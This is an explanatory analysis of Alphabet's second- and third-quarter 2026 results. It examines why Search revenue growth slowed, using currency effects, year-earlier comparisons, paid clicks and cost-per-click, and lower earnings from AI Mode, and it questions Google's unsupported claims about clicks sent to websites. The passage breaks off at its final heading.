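# Alphabet's second-quarter 2026 results: how to judge slower Search growth and Google's claims about clicks from AI search

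## What Alphabet reported and what Google claimed in July 2026

Alphabet is the American holding company that owns Google. About two thirds of its revenue comes from advertising, and more than three quarters of that advertising revenue comes from Google Search and a few smaller Google products. On 22 July 2026, Alphabet published its results for April to June. Search revenue grew 17% from a year earlier, compared with 19% in the previous quarter. Five days before the results, a Google executive wrote that the AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week. Alphabet reported the revenue in a filing with the US securities regulator, but Google published no data to support the claim about clicks.

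Both numbers bear on a worry about the AI-written answers that Google now shows on its own page for many questions. People who get their answer there may not visit the websites the information came from, which would hurt those sites' owners, and they may click on fewer ads, which would hurt Google.

### How a search earns money

Someone types a query, and Google returns a page of links. Nobody pays Google for most of them. If the query interests advertisers, the page also carries ads, and advertisers compete for the words that bring their ads up. Google charges an advertiser when a user clicks on the ad. That is a paid click, and the average amount Google charges for one is the cost-per-click. So the revenue from clicks on ads is simply

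paid clicks × cost-per-click,

and the number of paid clicks depends in turn on how many searches people make and how often a search ends in a click on an ad. "Monetisation" is the trade's word for how much advertising revenue a search, or a group of searches, brings in. For many searches the answer is nothing. Google also has to share some of the money: it pays browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to send searches its way.

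An organic click is a click on an unpaid link that takes the user to a website. Google earns nothing directly from these clicks, so its revenue doesn't show how many visitors it sends to websites. Suppose 100 people search for running shoes, and five of them click on ads at $2 each. Google earns $10 whether the other 95 visit a shoe review or leave without clicking on any result (a zero-click search).

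Alphabet reports search revenue under a line called Google Search & other. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the regulator, this line covers ads on Google's search pages and on other Google properties such as Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. YouTube ads and Google Network, the business of placing ads on other companies' websites and apps, each have their own line. "Search revenue" in news reports nearly always means all of Search & other, including ads on Gmail and Maps.

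Google has added two AI products to the results page, and together it calls them "AI features in Search". AI Overviews are AI-written summaries on the ordinary results page. AI Mode is a conversational form of Search that gives long answers and takes follow-up questions. It passed one billion monthly users after Google expanded it worldwide in October 2025. Both products link to websites, so an organic click can come from an AI answer as well as from the list of results below it.

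An impression is one showing of a link or an ad to a user, whether or not the user clicks it. In its filing, Alphabet counts impressions of ads on the Google Network. Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners, instead counts how often the owner's pages are shown in search results.

A click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by a total such as impressions or searches. If a link appears 500 times and users click on it ten times, its rate per impression is 2%. If 400 of 1,000 searches lead to a click, the rate per search is 40%. Clicks can rise even as the rate falls. If searches grow from 1,000 to 1,500 and the rate per search drops from 40% to 30%, clicks rise from 400 to 450. This matters here because Google's executives stress that the number of searches is growing.

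### From July to October

The events run in this order:

- **17 July.** Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president of Knowledge and Information, posted the claim about weekly clicks on LinkedIn, next to an older one that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks to the web every day.
- **18 July.** In Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, the trade journalist Matt Southern pointed out that Google had given no baseline, denominator or method for either figure.
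- **22 July.** Alphabet released its second-quarter results and held its call with investors. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and Google, repeated the weekly claim on the call.
- **23 July.** Southern covered the slowdown in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (2026). It was the first easing after four quarters in which growth had sped up.
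- **25 July.** Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Q2* (2026) put the two matters side by side: exact figures for revenue, and round claims about clicks that no outsider could check.
- **28 October.** Alphabet reported its third quarter. Search & other had grown 12%, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Alphabet's shares fell in after-hours trading all the same, as Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, reported for the Associated Press.

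### The second-quarter figures

By most measures the July results were strong. Alphabet's revenue was $119.8 billion, while analysts had expected $117.06 billion, according to *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026). The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from Alphabet's earnings release (2026). Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending.

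| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search & other | 54.2 | 63.3 | +17% |
| YouTube ads | 9.8 | 11.1 | +13% |
| Google Network | 7.4 | 7.3 | −1% |
| Subscriptions, platforms and devices | 11.2 | 12.9 | +15% |
| Google Cloud | 13.6 | 24.8 | +82% |
| **Total revenue** (with small items not shown) | 96.4 | 119.8 | +24% |
| Operating income | 31.3 | 40.8 | +30% |
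| Net income for common stockholders | 28.2 | 112.1 | +298% |
| Capital spending | 22.4 | 44.9 | +100% |
| Free cash flow | 5.3 | −5.9 | |

Search & other brought in $63.27 billion, still more than half of Alphabet's revenue, but it was no longer the largest source of growth. Quarterly revenue rose $23.4 billion from a year earlier, with $11.1 billion of the increase coming from Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI services to businesses, and $9.1 billion from Search & other. Total revenue could therefore grow 24% despite slower growth in Search.

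Most of the net income came from gains on Alphabet's shares in other companies, not from its own business. When those shares rise in value, Alphabet counts the rise as income even if it has sold none of them. Such gains are called "unrealised" and bring in no cash. In the second quarter Alphabet booked $99.0 billion of gains on its shareholdings, which added $77.1 billion to net income after tax. The gains were mostly unrealised, and in its quarterly report Alphabet attributed them mainly to the rocket company SpaceX, which had gone public in June, and to "a private company". Fortune (2026) identified Anthropic, the AI developer, as the other big source.

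Without the $77.1 billion, net income would have been about $35.0 billion, some 24% more than the year before, and earnings per share would have been $2.85 instead of $9.11. Analysts had forecast $2.88, but Alphabet published no adjusted figure to compare with that, and a $2.1 billion charge for a Swedish court case also reduced profit. Underlying profit was therefore good and close to expectations. Net income is a poor guide to Search because it includes gains and losses on Alphabet's shareholdings. In the third quarter, those shareholdings produced a loss of $8.66 billion and net income fell 24%, while operating income, which excludes such gains and losses, rose 30%, Xinhua reported.

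### Why Search matters to the AI build-out

Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. Roughly 60% went on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026). Operations generated $39.1 billion of cash, so free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion, down from plus $24.6 billion two quarters earlier.

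Alphabet covered the gap with outside money and had plenty left over. In June it raised a net $49.6 billion by issuing new shares, and over the quarter it raised another $20.3 billion by selling notes, a form of long-term debt. It also increased its planned capital spending for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. *Alphabet postQ*, an S&P Global analysis (Kataria, 2026), attributed a dip in the share price after the results to this spending.

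Alphabet still has to rely on its existing business, mainly advertising, for most of its profit. Google Services, the division that contains Search, YouTube, Android and subscriptions, made an operating income of $39.5 billion, and Google Cloud made $8.8 billion. Google Services therefore earned about 82% of what the two profitable divisions made between them. Alphabet's total operating income was lower than their sum, at $40.8 billion, because the company subtracts $1.8 billion of losses on its newer ventures and $5.8 billion of central costs, mostly shared AI research. Dividing Google Services' income by that reduced total gives 97%, which somewhat overstates the division's share of profit.

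Alphabet does not disclose how much of that comes from Search alone. It reports operating income by division, and Search & other is a revenue line within one division, making up about two thirds of that division's revenue. Even so, Search provides far more money for data centres than any other part of Alphabet. A lasting slowdown in Search would make Alphabet rely more on Cloud, or on borrowing and selling new shares.

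### Filed figures and executives' remarks

US law requires listed companies to file a public quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report has to follow accounting rules, and the chief executive and chief financial officer have to state whether the controls behind the company's disclosures work. Alphabet's report shows each revenue line beside its figure from a year earlier and defines terms such as "paid click".

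These figures have limits too. The quarterly accounts are unaudited, and Alphabet notes that it updates its methods of counting paid clicks from time to time. It reports paid clicks and cost-per-click only as percentage changes from a year earlier, so outsiders cannot work out from the report how many clicks Google sells or at what price.

US rules against misleading investors also cover posts, interviews and remarks on earnings calls, so a chief executive who repeats a number on a call is taking some risk if it is false. But unlike in a filing, nobody has to define "click" or "website", give the figure for the same week a year earlier, or report it again next quarter. Alphabet says in its earnings release that its executives may use X and LinkedIn to share information that matters to investors, but it states in its quarterly report that the content of those accounts is not part of the filing.

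In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) mixed reported results and Google's claims within a few minutes. Listeners could check the 17% growth in Search & other against that quarter's filing, but not the billions of weekly clicks, because the click measures Alphabet defines in the filing are about ads.

Pichai told investors that AI features were driving more searches. In its filing, Alphabet attributed the growth of Search & other, without naming AI, to more searches from wider use on mobile devices, higher spending by advertisers, and better ad formats and delivery. AI could have contributed to any of these factors, but the claim that it did rests on executives' statements.

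In Search Engine Journal, Southern described the gap as "two different disclosure standards within the same company". The description is fair, so readers have to judge the two July stories by different methods.

The revenue figures are solid, but it is unclear whether Search really lost pace in the second quarter or only faced a harder comparison with the year before. If it did slow, it is also unclear whether AI answers had anything to do with it. Google's figure of "billions" of clicks every week is too vague to show whether AI answers leave websites with more visitors or fewer, which is what their owners want to know. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) pointed out at the time that Fox did not say Google sends websites more clicks than it used to.

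## Did Search growth slow?

Reported Search growth fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. That alone does not show that the business weakened, because the quarter a year earlier may have been unusually strong, or the dollar may have risen against the other currencies in which Google sells ads. After a rough adjustment for the dollar, Search grew about as fast in the second quarter as in the first. Growth did slow in the third quarter, when revenue barely rose from the second.

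### The growth rates before rounding

Alphabet rounds growth to whole percentages, which can distort small changes between quarters. The table shows rates recalculated from the dollar figures in Alphabet's earnings releases, in billions. Search Engine Journal charted the same series up to the second quarter of 2026, and the last figure is the one Xinhua reported.

| Quarter | Search & other | Same quarter a year earlier | Growth as reported | Growth to one decimal |
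|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 50.702 | 46.156 | 10% | 9.8% |
| Q2 2025 | 54.190 | 48.509 | 12% | 11.7% |
| Q3 2025 | 56.567 | 49.385 | 15% | 14.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 63.073 | 54.034 | 17% | 16.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 60.399 | 50.702 | 19% | 19.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 63.271 | 54.190 | 17% | 16.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 63.35 | 56.567 | 12% | 12.0% |

For the second quarter of 2026, for example, $63.271 billion ÷ $54.190 billion = 1.168, or growth of 16.8%. Before rounding, the growth rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in that quarter and by 4.8 points in the next. Search & other revenue was $9.7 billion higher than a year earlier in the first quarter, $9.1 billion higher in the second and $6.8 billion higher in the third.

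The first quarter of 2026 stands out in this series. Search grew 16.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Pichai told investors that Search "continued to accelerate". So the growth reported in July was about the same as the growth investors had taken as good news six months earlier.

Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes seasonal swings such as Christmas advertising. But the growth rate can fall because the latest quarter was weak or because the earlier one was strong, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

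### The case for a tougher comparison

In July, few people made much of the slowdown. Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* (2026) noted "continued strength in Search" and did not mention that growth had eased. Fortune reported that advertising revenue was coming in strong. None of the nine analysts who asked questions on Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call asked why Search had slowed. Ron Josey of Citi said Google was "still growing 17%" and asked what was behind the record number of searches. Southern, in Search Engine Journal, was more cautious. He left open whether the quarter was a temporary dip or the start of a slower period, and warned that forecasts built on further acceleration might need another look.

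Daniel Sparks made the fullest case that little had changed in the Motley Fool's *Google Search Revenue Grew 17% Last Quarter, Down From 19%* (2026). He thought the Search figure deserved more attention than the spending plans, which had just sent Alphabet's shares down about 7%. He argued that the slowdown came mostly from a harder year-earlier comparison, because Search had grown 10% in the first quarter of 2025 and 12% in the second.

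Two-year growth is a way to test this. It compares a quarter with the same quarter two years earlier, so an unusually weak or strong quarter in the year between drops out of the calculation. It can also be worked out from the two annual rates:

two-year growth = (1 + this year's growth) × (1 + last year's growth) − 1.

Sparks combined the rounded growth rates, 19% with 10% for the first quarter and 17% with 12% for the second, and got about 31% both times. Dollar figures make the check more precise. The base figures for Search & other are $48.509 billion in the second quarter of 2024 (Alphabet's second-quarter release, 2025) and $49.385 billion in the third quarter of 2024 (Alphabet's third-quarter release, 2025).

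| Quarter | Search & other | Two years earlier | Two-year growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 60.399 | 46.156 | 30.9% | 14.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 63.271 | 48.509 | 30.4% | 14.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 63.35 | 49.385 | 28.3% | 13.3% |

Two-year growth therefore fell by about half a percentage point in the second quarter, too little to show in the rounded rates, and by another two points in the third.

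If two-year growth had stayed at 30.9% in the second quarter, growth over the latest year would have been 17.1% (1.3086 ÷ 1.1171 = 1.171). The tougher comparison alone would therefore have lowered growth from 19.1% to 17.1%. Actual growth was 16.8%, so the comparison accounts for 2.0 of the 2.4 points of slowdown.

If two-year growth had held at 30.4%, third-quarter growth would have been 13.9% (1.3043 ÷ 1.1454 = 1.139). Actual growth was 12.0%, so the year-earlier comparison accounts for 2.9 points of the 4.8-point slowdown. The other 1.9 points equal about $1.1 billion of quarterly revenue. Sparks wrote in July that a fall in two-year growth from 31% would be "the earlier warning worth acting on", and that test was met in October.

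Two-year growth is slow to reflect changes because half of it comes from the previous year. A business that grows 10% and then 19% has the same two-year growth as one that grows 19% and then 10%, although the first is speeding up and the second is slowing down. An unusual base quarter can also distort the measure. 2024 was a leap year, so its first quarter had an extra day of ad sales. Measured per day, two-year growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 32.3%, which makes the decline since then look steeper.

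A "tough comparison" also doesn't fully explain the lower growth rate. The comparison was tough because Search growth had sped up during 2025. If revenue had kept rising from quarter to quarter as it did that year, the annual growth rate would have stayed high. The lower rate means Search did not repeat the previous year's gains, which is a slowdown, though less serious than a fall in demand.

### From one quarter to the next

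Both measures so far cover growth over a year or more. The change from the previous quarter is more up to date, and comparing that change for the same quarter in different years removes most of the seasonal pattern.

| Change in Search & other | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter | +5.1% | +6.9% | +4.8% |
| Second to third quarter | +1.8% | +4.4% | +0.1% |

These steps are calculated from the same revenue figures as the growth rates, so they are not independent evidence, but they do show where the change happened. Annual growth falls whenever this year's step is smaller than last year's, and two-year growth falls whenever this year's step is smaller than the one two years ago.

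Search revenue rose 4.8% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, close to the 5.1% rise in 2024. The 6.9% rise in 2025 was unusually large, which fits what Sparks argued. The third quarter looks worse. A smaller rise than in 2025 was to be expected, because the 2025 rise had again been large, and Barchart noted that Search revenue in that quarter beat Wall Street's forecasts by 2.8%. But revenue rose only about 0.1% in 2026, from $63.27 billion to $63.35 billion, compared with 1.8% in 2024. That is a gain of about $80 million, down from $2.4 billion a year earlier. Because the third quarter is one day longer than the second, revenue per day fell by about 1%.

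A quarterly change can be badly misleading on its own. Search revenue fell 4.2% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 because the Christmas season was over, but that first quarter had the fastest annual growth in the series. Three years is also a short record for judging what a normal summer looks like. If advertisers move some of their spending by a few weeks, such as from July to June, they alter the quarterly change without changing their budgets.

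### The dollar

Google sells ads in many currencies but reports its revenue in dollars. When the dollar weakens, the same sales in euros or yen convert to more dollars, which makes growth look faster. Alphabet also publishes growth in "constant currency", which excludes the effects of exchange-rate movements and currency hedging, but its earnings releases give this rate only for the whole company, not for Search.

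Subtracting the difference between the two company-wide rates from Search growth still gives a rough estimate for Search. The table does this with the rates in Alphabet's releases, including its first-quarter release (2026).

| Quarter | Alphabet revenue growth | In constant currency | Currency effect, in points | Search growth without that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 12% | 14% | −2 | about 12% |
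| Q2 2025 | 14% | 13% | +1 | about 11% |
| Q3 2025 | 16% | 15% | +1 | about 14% |
| Q1 2026 | 22% | 19% | +3 | about 16% |
| Q2 2026 | 24% | 23% | +1 | about 16% |

By this estimate, Search grew by about 16% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, without the slowdown that Alphabet reported in July. A weaker dollar had inflated the reported growth rate more in the first quarter (19%) than in the second (17%).

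The tougher comparison also disappears once currency effects are removed. Without them, Search grew about 12% in the first quarter of 2025 and about 11% in the second, so the second quarter of 2026 had, if anything, a slightly easier comparison. The first quarter of 2025 looked weak largely because a strong dollar had reduced reported revenue. Sparks was probably right that demand had held up in the second quarter, but exchange rates explain the slowdown better than the tougher comparison cited in The Motley Fool. The two explanations overlap, so adding them together would count the same effect twice.

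This estimate is rough because Alphabet rounds both company rates to whole points, so each currency effect could be off by almost a point. Exchange rates may also affect Search more than the company as a whole. In July, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ashkenazi, told investors to expect the third-quarter effect mainly in Search and YouTube ads. If they do affect Search more, its currency swing between the first two quarters was probably larger than two points, which would make the second quarter look even better.

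Ashkenazi forecast that exchange rates would slightly reduce growth in the third quarter of 2026, after adding a point in the second. That change would lower Search growth by perhaps one to two points. Reported growth fell by almost five points, so currency can't explain most of the drop. The comparison also got harder, as year-earlier growth without currency effects rose from about 11% to about 14%. Exchange rates had added about a point to growth in both of those 2025 quarters, so adding the currency and comparison effects involves little double counting. Together they account for most of the drop.

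Growth in YouTube's ad revenue also slowed, from 13% to 9% in the third quarter, as Huamani reported, nearly as large a drop as the one in Search. YouTube's slowdown may have had separate causes, but the fact that both slowed at once suggests that some of the cause lay outside Search.

### The World Cup

The men's football World Cup may also have distorted the comparison with 2025, which had no tournament. Ashkenazi reported "strong ad growth related to the World Cup, particularly in YouTube ads", but gave no amount. Pichai said that use of Search reached a record during the tournament, but a search for a score or a kick-off time is probably worth little to most advertisers.

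The dates also make the World Cup a poor explanation for the third quarter. The tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July, according to PPC Land, so 20 of its days fell in the second quarter and 19 in the third. Any lift to Search could have slightly raised growth in both quarters, but it does little to explain why growth was so much lower in the third than in the second. Advertisers may have spent more heavily in June, before the knockout rounds, but Alphabet has published nothing that would show this.

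### Ashkenazi's warning and the October result

On the July call, Ashkenazi told investors, "In Q3, we will begin lapping an acceleration in Search performance." This meant the third quarter would be harder because its growth would be measured against a strong quarter a year earlier. Ashkenazi dated the acceleration to the third quarter of 2025. Reported growth rates had started rising a quarter before that, but the currency estimate also shows growth first picking up in the third quarter.

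S&P Global (2026) noted the warnings about both comparisons and currency. PPC Land concluded that third-quarter growth rates faced "tougher math regardless of underlying demand". Ashkenazi did not say how far growth might fall, but the figures available in July were enough to estimate it. If two-year growth stayed at 30.4%, Search would grow 13.9%. The change in exchange rates would subtract another one to two points, leaving roughly 12% to 13%. The reported figure was 12.0%.

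Some analysts had nevertheless expected more from Search, Huamani reported. After the July results, analysts raised their forecasts for Alphabet's third-quarter revenue by 2.2%, to $126.9 billion, with Google Cloud accounting for most of the increase, according to S&P Global. By October the average forecast had reached $127.97 billion. Alphabet reported slightly less, $127.58 billion, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. "Investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating," said David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, who linked this to the fear that AI would weaken Google's main business.

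That reaction looks excessive if the question is only whether Search did worse than the July figures implied, since its 12% growth was within the estimated range, though near the bottom. But the estimate assumes, without giving a reason, that the faster growth of 2025 would not continue. Search revenue hardly rose between the second and third quarters, despite the five-year high in query growth that Pichai had reported. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported from Alphabet's filing that advertisers paid for 8% more clicks than a year earlier, at prices 4% higher. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, judged all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown to be temporary, and noted that use of AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue.

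## Why growth slowed: ad clicks, prices and AI Mode

Search growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026 because the average price of an ad click rose more slowly, mostly due to exchange rates. Growth slowed more in the third quarter because ad clicks rose only 8% from a year earlier, compared with 13% in the second, even though searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Google says part of the reason is that searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones, but it has not said how much less or how many searches take place there.

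### Splitting growth into clicks and prices

Alphabet's quarterly filings give two figures that its October earnings release left out: the change in paid clicks and the change in cost-per-click, both measured against the same period a year earlier. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) defines paid clicks broadly. They "represent engagement by users" on all the properties in Search & other, not only on the search pages. Cost-per-click is "click-driven revenues divided by our total number of paid clicks". The two growth rates therefore combine like this:

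1 + revenue growth = (1 + growth in paid clicks) × (1 + growth in cost-per-click).

For the third quarter of 2026, the figures Rijo took from Alphabet's filing give 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123, or growth of about 12%, which matches the reported rate. The table shows the same calculation for other periods. The 2025 figures come from software company VectorShift's summary of Alphabet's October 2025 earnings call.

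| Period | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click | Growth from the two combined | Actual growth in Search & other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +7% | +7% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Q1 2026 | +13% | +5% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Q2 2026 | +13% | +3% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Q3 2026 | +8% | +4% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| First nine months of 2026 | +11% | +4% | 15.4% | 15.8% |

Rounding is enough to explain the small gaps between the last two columns. Alphabet gives both changes in whole percentages, so "+8%" can mean anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, and the third-quarter sum could be anywhere between 11.3% and 13.4%. The calculation also leaves out any revenue in Search & other that does not depend on clicks.

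Between the first and second quarters of 2026, growth in paid clicks stayed at 13% while growth in cost-per-click fell from 5% to 3%. The slowdown that Alphabet reported in July therefore came from slower growth in cost-per-click. A weaker dollar raises cost-per-click but not the number of clicks. Alphabet (2026) noted in its first-quarter filing that exchange rates had helped Search revenue, but did not repeat this in its second-quarter filing. Subtracting the company-wide currency gains, three points in the first quarter and one in the second, leaves cost-per-click growth of about 2% in both quarters.

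The number of clicks is better evidence for the currency explanation of July's figures than the revenue series alone, because weak demand for ads would probably have shown up in clicks too, and it did not.

In the third quarter, by contrast, price growth rose from 3% to 4%, while growth in paid clicks fell from 13% to 8%. If clicks had kept growing at 13%, Search revenue would have grown about 17.5%. Exchange rates did not cause the slowdown in clicks, but they may have held back revenue. If they did, as Ashkenazi had forecast, prices excluding the currency effect rose more than 4%, about twice as fast as in the first half.

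Google Network's revenue fell only 1% in the second quarter, but Alphabet showed 12% fewer ads there and charged 13% more for each. In the third quarter it showed 14% fewer and charged 14% more, according to Rijo. The decline came from AdSense, which places ads on websites, while AdMob, which places them in apps, grew. Fewer visits to websites would produce this pattern, but so would websites switching to other ad sellers, which makes it weak evidence about traffic from Search.

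### More searches, but fewer ad clicks for each one

Google does not publish the growth rate of searches, but Pichai said it was the highest in five years, which is enough for a rough calculation. If searches grew faster in the third quarter than in the second while growth in paid clicks fell from 13% to 8%, the growth rate of paid clicks per search fell by roughly four percentage points or more (1.08 ÷ 1.13 = 0.956). If searches grew by more than 8%, the average search led to fewer ad clicks than a year earlier.

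The calculation is approximate because paid clicks include those on ads in Gmail and other places where people see ads without searching. But those clicks could explain the whole change only if they had been a large share of the total and had fallen sharply.

Part of the answer is that most searches carry no ads. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan said 20% of searches have historically carried ads. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, did not dispute the figure and said there was "upside in that coverage number". An increase in searches can therefore bring in almost no revenue if it comes from the other 80%, such as searches for World Cup scores. AI Mode could have the same effect if Google counts every follow-up question as a query. Someone who asks about running shoes and then asks four follow-up questions would make five queries while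 shopping for one pair.

A less worrying possibility for Google is that AI tools are shortening the path to a purchase, so that more of the people who reach a shop buy something. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked about this on the same call. A shopper who has already compared products in an AI answer may click on one ad instead of three, and the advertiser would be willing to pay more for that click because it would be worth more. Clicks would slow and prices would rise, as they did in the third quarter. Schindler replied to Shmulik that this was an "expansionary moment" for Search and gave no figures on purchases.

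Rising prices don't prove Shmulik's theory, though. Advertisers may bid more because there are fewer clicks to compete for. The average price also rises when cheap clicks disappear, even if no advertiser pays more than before. Alphabet lists device mix, geographic mix and product mix among the factors that affect cost-per-click but doesn't break the average down by any of them.

### What Google said about earnings from AI answers

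In October, Schindler gave investors a more direct reason for part of the slowdown: AI Mode earns less from its queries than traditional Search does. Southern (2026) reported this on the day of the results in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Schindler also cited currency movements and changes in advertiser spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026).

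Google had sounded more confident in October 2025. Schindler told investors then that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as the existing baseline, according to VectorShift. In July 2026 he said that earnings on searches with AI Overviews remained encouraging even as Google showed the Overviews on more commercial searches, PPC Land reported.

Those statements were about AI Overviews, not AI Mode, so they do not contradict what he said in October 2026. AI Overviews appear on the ordinary results page, which can still carry its usual ads, whereas Google was still working out how to put ads in AI Mode. In April, Schindler described one AI Mode ad format as a pilot and another as a test. An investor who took the reassurance about AI Overviews to cover all AI answers in Search read too much into it.

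The change of wording about AI Overviews is harder to interpret. "Encouraging" could describe a rate slightly above the old one or well below it, which makes it less testable than "approximately the same rate." Schindler may only have varied his language, but the 2025 statement is no longer good evidence for 2026 because Google has extended AI Overviews to more of the searches that advertisers care about.

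Even the 2025 comparison may mislead, depending on how Google made it. Searches that bring up an AI Overview differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the summary with the effect of the type of search. A fair test would show the summary to only some of the users making similar searches and compare the ad revenue.

### How a change in the mix holds back revenue

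Revenue can grow more slowly than searches when the kind of search that earns less becomes a larger share of the total, even if neither kind earns less per search than before. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose Google handles 100 searches, of which 90 are ordinary and earn $1 each, and 10 are in AI Mode and earn 50 cents each. Revenue is $90 + $5 = $95. A year later there are 120 searches, and AI Mode's share has risen from 10% to 25%, so 90 are ordinary and 30 are in AI Mode. Revenue is now $90 + $15 = $105. Searches have grown 20%, but revenue only about 10.5%. If all 20 extra searches had been ordinary, revenue would have been $115, a rise of 21%.

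Google lost no revenue in this example, because ordinary searches stayed at 90 and AI Mode brought in an extra $10. Average revenue per search fell from 95 cents to 87.5 cents only because the added searches earned less on average than the old ones. AI Mode can reduce revenue only if some of its searches replace ordinary ones. The table keeps the same prices and the same 30 AI Mode searches, and varies how many of the 20 new ones replace ordinary searches.

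| | Ordinary searches | AI Mode searches | Revenue | Growth in searches | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 90 | 10 | $95 | | |
| None of the 20 replaces an ordinary search | 90 | 30 | $105 | +20% | +10.5% |
| 10 of the 20 do | 80 | 30 | $95 | +10% | 0% |
| 15 of the 20 do | 75 | 30 | $90 | +5% | −5.3% |

These results depend on *r*, what an AI Mode search earns as a fraction of an ordinary one, and *s*, the share of AI Mode searches that replace an ordinary one. On average, each AI Mode search changes revenue by *r* − *s* times what an ordinary search earns. If *r* is one half, Google gains revenue as long as fewer than half of its AI Mode searches replace ordinary ones.

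Schindler defended AI Mode by telling investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental," according to TechSpot, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. If this is true, *s* is below one half, but AI Mode could still reduce revenue if *r* is lower than *s*. Suppose an AI Mode search earns a fifth as much as an ordinary one and 40% of AI Mode searches replace ordinary ones. Most AI Mode searches would then be incremental, but each would reduce Google's revenue by an average of 20% of what an ordinary search earns.

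If every AI Mode search were incremental, AI Mode could only have added to Search revenue. Its low earnings could then explain the gap between growth in searches and growth in revenue, but not a loss of existing business. So either Schindler meant only that gap, or AI Mode is replacing some searches that used to earn more.

The rule assumes that the replaced searches earned an average amount, but they may have earned more or less. Schindler said many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning they come early in shopping, when people are still working out what they want. Those searches may never have earned much on the ordinary results page, in which case Google loses little when they move to AI Mode. It loses a lot more if people also make their final price comparisons there.

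### How much of the slowdown AI Mode can explain

Search grew 12.0% in the third quarter, compared with the 12% to 13% that the July figures implied. By that estimate, AI Mode and changes in advertiser spending together reduced Search growth by at most about one percentage point, worth about $570 million in the quarter.

If AI Mode searches earn half as much as ordinary ones, moving a little under 2% of Search's business into AI Mode would be enough to produce such a loss. Schindler's explanation is therefore believable, even if most people have barely changed how they search.

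AI Mode's effect could be larger. Someone who expected revenue to keep up with the number of searches would have forecast growth above 12% to 13%, leaving a bigger gap to explain. How much of the slowdown AI Mode caused therefore depends on how fast revenue would have grown without it, which the accounts can't show.

AI Mode alone does not easily explain the timing of the slowdown. Pichai was already reporting strong growth in AI Mode's users and usage in April, and paid clicks still grew 13% in both the first and second quarters. A gradual move to AI Mode should slow click growth gradually, but growth fell by five points in a single quarter. The move may have sped up over the summer, or spread to searches that advertisers value more. Otherwise, something else must have contributed, such as the tougher comparison or the changes in advertiser spending that Schindler mentioned.

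Google doesn't publish AI Mode's share of queries, the growth rate of queries, or the average revenue per query in either AI Mode or ordinary Search. With those figures, readers could replace the invented numbers above with real ones. They would still need to know how many AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches, because Schindler's statement that a "majority" are incremental could mean anything from 51% to 99%.

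### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% on 29 October, the day after the results, cutting the company's market value by nearly $500 billion, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The headline links the fall to AI Mode, but investors had other reasons to sell.

Huamani reported that Alphabet earned $2.12 per share, against forecasts of around $3.01. The loss on Alphabet's shareholdings accounts for 55 cents of the difference, and a $1.0 billion charge for two European fines, which Rijo found in the filing, accounts for perhaps eight cents more. Without both, earnings would still have been about 25 cents below forecasts. Capital spending reached $51.4 billion, and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Ashkenazi repeated that spending would rise significantly in 2027.

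The revenue figures suggest that advertising was the weak spot. Alphabet's total revenue missed the average forecast by only about $0.4 billion, but Google Cloud beat its forecast by $1.1 billion, bringing in $30.71 billion when analysts had expected $29.57 billion, according to TechSpot. If the two forecasts are comparable, revenue outside Cloud fell about $1.5 billion short of expectations, and most of that revenue is advertising.

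A shortfall of that size can't by itself justify a $500 billion loss in market value. Even $1.5 billion every quarter would be $6 billion a year, or 1.2% of that loss. Investors must have changed their expectations for later years, about Search's earnings, Alphabet's spending on data centres, or both. We can't tell which from the share price. It is also poor evidence on whether AI Mode is damaging Search, because investors had no more data on AI Mode's earnings than anyone else.

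### A passing stage or lasting erosion

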